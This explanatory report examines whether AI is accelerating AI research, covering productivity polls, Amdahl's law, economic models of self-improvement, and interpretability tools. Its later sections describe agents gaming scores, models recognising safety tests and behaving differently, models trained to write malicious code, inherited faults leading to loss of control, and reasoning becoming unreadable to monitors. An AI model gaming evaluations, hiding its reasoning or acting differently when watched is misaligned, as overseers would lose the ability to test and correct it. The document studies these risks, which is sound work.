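In October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The numbers come from interviews and informal polls on Slack. The Indian Express describes 12 as an average, and Infobae as the upper end.

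If these estimates were right, we might expect Anthropic to progress much more than twice as fast. Amdahl's law, which has come up several times already, gives one reason why it might not. The law is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers in which only some of the work can be shared among processors. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

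overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A hypothetical research project takes 11 days. A researcher spends six of them writing code and analysing results, and the other five waiting for training runs, attending meetings and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the first kind of work 12 times as fast, those six days become half a day and the other five don't change. The project then takes five and a half days, so it is twice as fast. In the formula, *p* is 6/11 and *s* is 12. Nobody has measured these fractions at Anthropic, and the example shows only that the two numbers can be consistent.

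With the older model's sixfold speed-up, the same six days of work would have taken one day, and the whole project would have taken six. Doubling the reported uplift from 6 to 12 therefore made the project only 9% faster. An infinitely fast AI would still leave the other five days of work, so it could make the project at most 2.2 times as fast as it would be without AI.

To make the project four times as fast, AI would have to speed up more kinds of work. If it did nine of the 11 days' work 12 times as fast, the project would take two and three-quarter days. Anthropic's future pace therefore depends less on how much faster Claude becomes at coding than on whether it can take over other work, such as choosing experiments. Researchers could also save some of the five other days by planning one project while another is training, or by using better code to shorten the training run.

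Besides Amdahl's law, another possible explanation is that the staff are wrong. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort, and in its own trial, experienced developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Staff may also be thinking of the tasks on which they use AI most, or counting extra work of little value. Even a true doubling of research labour wouldn't necessarily double progress, because experiments need computing power and good ideas become harder to find.

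### What Anthropic had said before

METR's result was higher than the figures Anthropic had published. Anthropic's August risk report stated that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, but did not claim a sustained doubling.

That phrase matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold of two years of progress in one year. By the time it reaches that rate, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97, just under the threshold, when it used Anthropic's private numbers to check the August statement. A reader of the public report could easily have guessed a much lower number, and METR, which also saw a private version, concluded that the public one "overall understates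 the level of acceleration".

An uncertainty range as wide as 1.5 to 2.8 makes 1.97 indistinguishable from 2.03, so nobody can tell exactly when the threshold of 2 is crossed. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. It based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. Crossing the threshold doesn't show whether the acceleration could sustain itself, which depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

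### Evidence from other companies' work

The strongest evidence against a general doubling comes from tasks that staff give to AI. Naam estimated that AI completes tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time at OpenAI, and tasks of about nine minutes at the same rate at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

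Forecasters who start from benchmarks get far higher estimates. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% time horizon roughly doubled with every five points on the Epoch index. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam's more serious point is that the gap is widening, because the real tasks lengthened much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. The gap's size isn't decisive by itself, since a quantity that doubles every few months could go from minutes to hours within a few years.

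Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. They come from different companies, and finishing a task reliably alone is different from helping someone with it. A researcher who checks every result can benefit from an agent that reliably does 16-minute jobs and sometimes does much longer ones. If AI mostly helps in this way, a company could speed up while its agents remained poor at long projects. METR's result would then be weaker evidence that agents will soon do such projects alone.

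METR's index might also be misleading about work that is hard to grade. If AI has improved mainly at tasks with clear answers, a doubling on such tasks would exaggerate the change in useful ability. The index could also understate that change. Rodriguez notes that scores on mathematics tests haven't begun rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

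### Is the rate of discovery rising?

If AI were making research much faster, discoveries should be arriving faster too. METR's August 2026 note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* compares the number of public discoveries in 2026 with earlier years, including discoveries that nobody credited to AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest rise is in the number of security flaws disclosed. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. For cURL, a program that transfers data, the count rose from nine to 36 by late June. But more reports don't mean an equal rise in danger or value. Severe flaws increased less than minor ones. In one database, the number of known flaws grew by 45% in half a year, while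 the number that attackers were known to have used grew by 10%.

Mathematics has probably sped up too, but this is harder to measure. The monthly number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server nearly doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. METR therefore looked at lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. In 2026, people working with AI solved three problems or parts of problems on these lists, which METR calls weak evidence of acceleration.

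The third group, optimizations, is the most relevant to AI research. METR examined seven long-running efforts to make algorithms faster or better and found no clear change of pace in any of them. Two involve training neural networks. The nanoGPT contest is to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on fixed hardware. Training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that. In a similar contest using the CIFAR-10 images, an AI system from Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which isn't unusually large compared with earlier gains in the contest.

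METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported that language models could cheaply and easily improve solutions to optimization problems. People may have spent much more money on AI that looks for security flaws, or AI may be better at that kind of problem. Some nanoGPT contestants may also have used AI without crediting it, because contestants have regularly broken records since September 2025.

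The remaining explanation is secrecy. AI companies have the most reason to look for better training algorithms and to keep any they find unpublished. Secrecy would explain why the public record in August differed from what METR saw at Anthropic over the following weeks, but only the redacted evidence could show whether that explanation is true.

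## Economic models of AI improving AI

AI could double a company's rate of progress once, or each gain could help produce a larger one. The outcome depends on whether AI's help with research grows faster than the research gets harder. A group of nine economists led by METR's Tom Cunningham built a series of models to study this, starting with a standard model of innovation and adding AI to it one step at a time.

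### Why research gets harder

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which new ideas come from researchers and from earlier ideas. For AI, the stock of ideas is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when a company can reach the same capability with half the training computation. If *L* is the amount of research labour, researchers improve *A* at a speed *Ȧ* proportional to

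*L*^λ × *A*^φ

The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent φ is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency, so if *A* is 1% higher, the same researchers improve it φ% faster. Earlier discoveries can raise φ by giving researchers better tools, or lower it by using up the easy ideas. For example, AI companies have already gained what they could from removing duplicated text from their training data (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

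A team of fixed size can keep *A* growing at a constant rate only if φ is 1. Suppose *A* is 100 and the team adds 10 a year, which is 10% growth. When *A* reaches 200, the team has to add 20 a year to keep growth at 10%. If φ is 0.6, the team adds only about 15, and growth falls to 7.6%.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) as evidence that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put φ below 1, so a fixed number of AI researchers would make slower and slower progress without help from AI.

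### Adding AI to the research

The next version of the model adds AI capability, *C*, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and on the computing power used for training. Capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and those make the next AI more capable. The strength of this loop is the product of two elasticities. One is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, written ε(*C*,*A*). The other is the percentage by which improvements speed up when capability rises by 1%, written ε(*Ȧ*,*C*). With staff and computing power held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

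φ + ε(*Ȧ*,*C*) × ε(*C*,*A*) > 1

The help researchers get from existing algorithms, plus the help they get through AI, must more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

Two examples with invented numbers show how the condition works. In both, φ is 0.6 and a 1% rise in capability speeds up improvements by 0.5%.

- **Fades:** a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, so the total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.85.
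- **Accelerates:** a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 1%, so the total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.1.

The table shows what happens to a growth rate that starts at 10% a year.

| Case | Total elasticity | Growth after efficiency doubles once | Growth after it doubles ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.6 | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| Fades | 0.85 | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Accelerates | 1.1 | 10.7% | 20% |

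In the fading case, AI speeds up research, but growth still slows. In the accelerating case, efficiency would in theory become infinite after a century. This would take nine years if efficiency started by tripling every year, roughly as fast as AI's algorithmic efficiency has been growing. Both figures depend on the elasticities staying constant, which Cunningham and colleagues think unlikely.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

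To compare the condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

return to research × rise in research effort per unit of capability × units of capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are estimated to have been tripling every year, which makes the return 1. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 15 points when training computation grows tenfold. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, the third factor is 15 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 6.5. The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

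A one-point gain on the index must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

The actual productivity gain is estimated at about 9% a point. The baseline is Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over those 16 points, as they estimated in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, each point multiplied their productivity by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. At 15% a point, their productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

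Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only labour, and research needs computing power too. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, quadrupling it raises total effort to only 1.6 times its previous level, or by about 3% per point.

Other uncertainties point in the opposite direction. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and recent gains in capability have probably helped research more than earlier ones. The return to research could also be higher. Another estimate in the paper puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9%. In a note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say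 they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR later found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, as Infobae reported in November. This doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because a weaker loop could also double the pace. At 9% a point, the strength of the loop is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so each gain leads to another 0.6 times as large. The total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ..., or 2.5. If a company keeps adding people and chips at its usual rate, such a loop could eventually make its progress two and a half times as fast. A doubling would take only about 8% a point. In this model, METR's result therefore fits the 9% estimate better than the 3% one, but it doesn't imply 15%.

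Informal polls of Anthropic's staff suggest a stronger loop. Their estimate of their own productivity doubled in a few months, from six times to 12 times. If the two models were less than five points apart, that would be a rise of more than 15% a point. But METR gives these polls little weight, and they too measure labour rather than total research effort.

### What could weaken the loop

Cunningham and colleagues consider shortages of labour, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI agents.

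People remain a bottleneck if AI can do only some parts of research. Kwa's analysis of the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output shows how this could happen even if AI is extremely good at coding. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will use the time AI saves them to do that other work instead of writing more code. For code output to rise eightfold in that case, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast.

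Running more agents may also bring smaller and smaller gains. METR measured this in the nanoGPT training contest. Contributors' estimates suggest that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time. Agents find their first improvements much more cheaply, but their gains level off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and a colleague compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take all the fruit within reach. The evidence comes from a single run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test also reveals very little about how much AI speeds up human researchers.

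Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of data is likely to limit AI progress. Some argue that most apparent progress in algorithms has come from better data. Filtering pretraining text seems to give a one-time boost, but AI could help create new tasks for reinforcement learning. Others find that better algorithms mostly let a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely.

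The benefit of new algorithms may depend on how much computing power is used for training. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more at larger scale provided a factor of 2,700, and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. If a company stopped adding computing power, even excellent new algorithms might therefore help it little. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their companies were building larger models. If computing power were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit small ones.

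Some improvements also have a ceiling. If the code that controls a company's chips uses 50% of their capacity, AI can at most double the code's speed. Progress can therefore come in spurts, as AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part becomes the limit.

AI might also improve mainly at work that a computer can check, such as optimising algorithms. The loop of AI improving AI could then sustain itself while the abilities that matter to most of the economy grew much more slowly. Better AI also earns companies more money, which they spend on chips and data. This slower loop could sustain an acceleration even if better software alone couldn't.

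### Can better thinking replace experiments?

The most disputed question is whether research can speed up without more computing power for experiments. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between researchers' thinking and computing power. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress.

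Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per employee, the two inputs are good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

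They then counted frontier-scale experiments instead of computation. A frontier-scale experiment is a training run as large as those for the company's biggest models. These models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace experiments with more staff. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

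Which of the two estimates applies depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. If they predict them well, AI researchers could test thousands of ideas on small models. If not, progress depends on how many frontier-scale experiments a company can run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, more efficient algorithms don't increase that number, because they make research computation and frontier training more effective in the same proportion. AI could relax the limit by continually getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. This may be difficult, since the methods that agents found on small models in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment did not transfer cleanly to production scale.

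The data are too weak to choose confidently between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, so the frontier-scale estimate assumes a constant number of experiments. If the true ratio changed a lot over the years, that estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu price computation differently. Another result counts against it, because allowing for the size of frontier models greatly changed σ, which shouldn't have happened if total computation were the right measure.

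### Why full automation is not enough

Whitfill and Wu model an AI that can replace every human researcher. A company with such an AI can multiply its research labour by running more copies. Better algorithms let it run more copies on the same chips, but this doesn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and labour and computing power are equally important. If a company has 1 unit of each, its research effort is also 1. With ten times as much labour and the same computing power, its effort is 1.8. With a million times as much labour, it is just under 2. After that, better algorithms add researchers but almost no research effort, so growth slows whenever φ is below 1.

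The table applies Whitfill and Wu's conditions to a company with fully automated research, again with φ at 0.6. It sets λ at 0.5, so doubling research effort speeds up progress by about 41%.

| Can labour replace computing power? | Condition for an explosion | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ below 1) | φ > 1 | 0.6 | fades |
| Moderately (σ equal to 1, labour counts for half) | φ + 0.5λ > 1 | 0.85 | fades |
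| Easily (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1 | explodes |

If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find. But then a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Software improvements alone

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also starts from fully automated research. Its measure, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the simple case where experiments aren't a bottleneck, *r* equals λ/(1 − φ), and software progress accelerates on fixed hardware if *r* is above 1. The bottom row of the table above has an *r* of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25.

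Tadepalli compares published estimates of *r*. Eth and Davidson's range is 1 to 4. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Houlden (2025), uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on progress in computer vision. A study of computer chess gives 0.83. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling of total research raises the growth rate by 15%. At 0.4, each doubling cuts the rate by a third, and at 3.6, it multiplies the rate by six. Past progress therefore doesn't settle whether better software alone would be enough to keep growth accelerating, and the outcomes range from a rapid slowdown to an explosive speedup.

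An explosion could go further the longer *r* stays above 1, which depends on how soon researchers run out of good ideas.

### A reproduction number for AI

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences models this limit. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the number of people that each person with an infection goes on to infect:

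*R* = χ*a*/*h*

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that gets through the company's development process, and *h* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. This is nearly the same condition as Cunningham and colleagues', and in their terms *h* is 1 − φ. In the fading illustration above, *R* is 0.25/0.4, or about 0.6. In the accelerating one, it is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25.

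The share χ can be high even when people still do much of the work, if they review and use AI's results efficiently, and it can be low at a fully automated laboratory if its results keep failing their tests. In the simplest version of the model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress but doesn't change *R*. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that AI's improvement is leading to further improvement, and an *R* just above 1 may be hard to notice at first.

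Burtsev models the limit by setting today's capability at 0 and the most that current methods can achieve at 1. In his reference case, *h* is 2/(1 − *x*), where *x* is the capability reached so far. If χ*a* stays at 5, *R* starts at 2.5, then falls to 1 when *x* reaches 0.6 and to 0.5 when *x* reaches 0.8. The self-amplifying phase therefore ends well before progress does. A major scientific advance could raise the limit and start another phase.

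The time needed to build each successor also limits how fast AI can improve. If *R* is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, extra research effort can't make a small gain grow more than 50% every six months. A company would have to shorten the cycle to go faster.

Burtsev also shows that companies can have a self-amplifying loop together even when none has one alone. Suppose two rival companies copy each other's ideas, and each gain at one leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large there and another 0.4 times as large at the other. The combined reproduction number is 1.1, and gains grow when it is above 1. Data from inside a single company might therefore miss an acceleration across the industry. Burtsev's numerical scenarios compare possible outcomes and don't estimate how likely they are.

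### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, objects to models that treat research labour as a single quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

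With staff and computing power fixed, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, without gaining more automated researchers.

For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return that must be above 1. His best estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon. In his model, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. He counts only the part of the horizon's growth that came from better software, and gets a return of 3.45.

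These figures are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. In 49% of the simulations, both returns were above 1, and in 80%, efficiency was the lower of the two. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs would.

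The capability estimate is probably less secure than it looks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He bases the lengths of research tasks on METR's collection of self-contained software tasks, but AI research may include many more long tasks. His model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so it overstates the chance of an explosion if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right. But it may understate the effect of an AI with better research taste than any person, because he counts such an AI only as a more efficient worker.

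Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough to cause an explosion today, whereas Tadepalli asks whether it would be strong enough in the long run, after AI had taken over most research tasks. The loop could therefore be below the threshold now and still lead to an explosion later. In Tadepalli's model, this can happen even though some tasks always require people, as long as the share of such tasks shrinks fast enough.

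## Whether people could still understand systems designed by machines

The last part of the two-step claim is that people will lose the ability to predict or understand AI systems once machines design them. Three abilities are involved: predicting what a new system can do, explaining how it works inside, and checking that it behaves as its makers intend. People often have some of these without the others. An anaesthetist can predict that a gas will make a patient unconscious and can monitor the patient to check that it is safe, although nobody can fully explain how general anaesthetics act on the brain.

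### Predicting a more intelligent system

One argument comes from the mathematician and science fiction novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a mind far more intelligent than a normal human's. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else" (quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*). An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do. Vinge concluded that people will no longer be able to extrapolate history once greater intelligences exist, and he wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that technology was about to create them.

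Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published much of his work on AI, illustrates the point with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as it did by making that move yourself. So to make it better at chess than they were, its programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its moves, though they could still predict that it would usually win.

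Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. A move that seemed unlikely to you is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has a strength you missed.

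This kind of confidence depends on knowing the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the goal of winning into it, but nobody writes a goal into a language model. Developers reward some kinds of behaviour and then have to infer what the model has learned, and agents have already learned to raise a score without doing the task it was meant to measure. Someone who knows that a system is very capable but is wrong about its goal will confidently predict the wrong outcome.

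A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that people could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations by hand. That would take impossibly long, but engineers do something similar when they run a copy of a new model to see what it does. They learn how it behaves in the situations they tried, but need a more general reason to trust it in others. As Arbital points out, people have to approve the design of a more capable successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

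Vinge's argument depends on how capable the new system is, though, not on who designed it. People designed Deep Blue, and if they designed an AI more intelligent than themselves without help from machines, they would be just as unable to foresee its particular actions. So the argument supports the third proposition only to the extent that machines would design more capable systems than people could.

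### Speed, unfamiliar designs and inherited faults

Other arguments are more specific to machine designers, which can produce more work than anyone can read. ASI-Arch, the system that designed new forms of linear attention, ran 1,773 experiments. Studying each one for an hour would take a person about 44 working weeks.

Machines may produce designs unlike anything people are used to. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a system that searches possibilities people find hard to think about can be unpredictable even if it isn't more intelligent than people.

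Today's models occasionally behave in ways their makers didn't intend. Anthropic worries that models could pass these faults on to the successors they build, and that the faults could become more common and less well understood until people lose control. Models already contribute to one another's training, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Whether a fault grows depends on how much of it each generation passes on. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *f* of its tasks, and each generation multiplies that fraction by *m*. After *n* generations the fraction is

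*f* × *m*ⁿ

If *f* is one in 10,000 and *m* is 2, then after ten generations the model misbehaves in about a tenth of its tasks. If *m* is one half, the misbehavior nearly disappears. Nobody has measured *m*, and better training could push it below 1. Anthropic also considers the possibility that well-behaved models would find new ways to make their successors safe, or stop development if they couldn't.

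A fault that simply became more common would also become easier to find. If testers run 1,000 independent tests, they have about a 10% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 fault at least once. If the fault's rate doubles seven times, it occurs in more than 1% of tasks, and they are almost certain to see it. The worrying faults are therefore those that become more common only in situations the tests don't cover, or that a model doesn't show when it recognises a test.

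### People can't fully explain today's models either

The strongest reply is that people have already lost much of the understanding they are forecast to lose. People can't tell from a model's billions of parameters why it behaves as it does. The parameters are equally hard to interpret whether engineers or an AI wrote the training program, because the difficulty comes from training, which sets the parameters.

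Machine design could still make AI systems harder to understand. When a model behaves oddly today, its developers can ask a colleague what changed in the training data and why. If agents had made the change, the developers would have to work out why from the agents' records, which might be too long to read.

A machine might also choose a model architecture that is harder to inspect, as people have begun to do. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI built part of GPT-6 Astra as a "looped Transformer". An ordinary reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and feeds it back into the network to produce the next step. People can read this text to see what the model is doing. A looped Transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before it writes anything, so part of its reasoning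 leaves no text.

Looping is meant to reduce costs. Kahn cites studies in which looped Transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki expects that chains of thought may become harder to monitor anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

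Several of the critics were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody can read any of a model's reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out that when OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

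An AI designer told to get the best performance for the least computing power would have the same reason to choose loops. It would consider legibility only if people made it part of the score. In ASI-Arch, a language model that judged qualities such as elegance supplied a third of each design's score, and a company could reward legible reasoning in a similar way. But the company would need a good measure of legibility and would have to accept a more expensive model. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has called for an industry standard with detailed technical specifications, since a company that pays for legibility when its competitors don't is at a disadvantage.

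### Circuits that no engineer would have drawn

Machines have already produced unfamiliar designs in electronics. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described one of the first in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used a chip whose cells and connections a program can rearrange. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, loaded each candidate circuit onto the chip and measured how well it distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The algorithm then bred the next generation from the better circuits.

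After thousands of generations, the algorithm produced a working circuit in an area of ten cells by ten. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) explains that the circuit had no external components and no clock, the regular pulse that keeps most digital circuits in step. A few cells looked unnecessary because they had no path of connections to the working part of the circuit, yet the circuit performed worse if Thompson fixed their output at a constant value.

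Engineers normally treat the cells of such a chip as simple switches and ignore their finer electrical behaviour. The algorithm measured the performance of a real chip, so it could use any physical effect that helped. It had no built-in knowledge of electronics, which shows that a design can be very hard to explain even if the designer has no intelligence.

Thompson could easily check the circuit by playing it the two tones, but that test doesn't show whether the circuit would work on another chip of the same type or in a hotter room. An engineer who understands a design can often work out which conditions will cause trouble. Without that understanding, the engineer has to test each condition separately, which takes longer, and may not think of the one that matters.

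More recently, at the end of 2024, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University and his colleagues reported training a neural network to estimate how a pattern of metal on a radio chip would affect radio waves. A program then searched for patterns with the properties they wanted. The resulting designs look random, and Sengupta said people can't really understand them, although they can work better than conventional designs. He also said human designers still had to correct some of the program's mistakes.

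People have no simple explanation for why the pattern has that shape. But they know the physical laws that govern the waves, so they can simulate any pattern, and they can measure the finished chip. They can also state precisely what the chip should do. A general-purpose AI system is harder to check, because no list of measurements covers everything its makers want from it.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

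People can sometimes learn what a machine has discovered. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

They first looked for directions in the network's internal numbers that corresponded to plans on the board. They kept those containing information that didn't appear in the network's representation of human games, then discarded any that a second AI couldn't learn from examples. For each remaining concept, they selected chess positions in which that concept determined AlphaZero's move.

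Four grandmasters each first chose moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
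| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together they got 13 of 52 positions right before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The fourth grandmaster got just one more position right. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the positions may have varied in difficulty, and the study had no comparison group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers.

The grandmasters' comments are further evidence that they learned something. One called a plan to advance a pawn in front of his own king "not natural", but could explain why it worked once he had seen the calculations. His score on that concept rose from zero to two out of four. Another concept, which involved accepting a loss of material for more space, seems not to have been learned. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson, then rejected it in a similar position afterwards.

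The study shows that people can learn some superhuman knowledge. It doesn't show how much, because the researchers had already removed any concept that the second AI couldn't learn. The pupils were also some of the best players in the world, and they learned how to find good moves, not how the network calculates them. A company that wanted to understand a machine-designed AI would need similarly expert pupils who could learn faster than the machines produced new designs.

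### Reading words that a model hasn't written

Interpretability researchers try to explain the calculations inside a model. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens. This tool uses a model's state partway through a calculation to estimate which words that state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

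At each layer of a Transformer, the state for each fragment of text is a long list of numbers, *h*. The lens is a table of numbers, *J*, with one such table for each layer:

*J* = average of (change in the final layer's state ÷ small change in *h*)

Gurnee and colleagues average over many positions in 1,000 different texts to find what *h* generally inclines the model to say, rather than how the model uses it in one particular text. They then multiply the current *h* by *J* and pass the result through the last step of the model, which normally turns the final state into a choice of word. This gives a ranked list of words.

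When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the request or the answer. Other lists indicated that the model had noticed a bug in some code or suspected that search results contained hidden instructions. Two models deliberately trained to misbehave also produced revealing words. One tended to write malicious code, and its lists included "secretly" and "trick".

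These words also seem to affect the model's reasoning. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the part of the model's state that the lens can read. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complicated reasoning. In some safety tests, the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved worse. A tool for explaining a model can therefore show when a test of its behaviour is misleading.

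The lens covers only part of what happens inside the model. Anthropic notes that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts or using correct grammar. The lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in its basic form it can find only concepts that match a single word or part of a word. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

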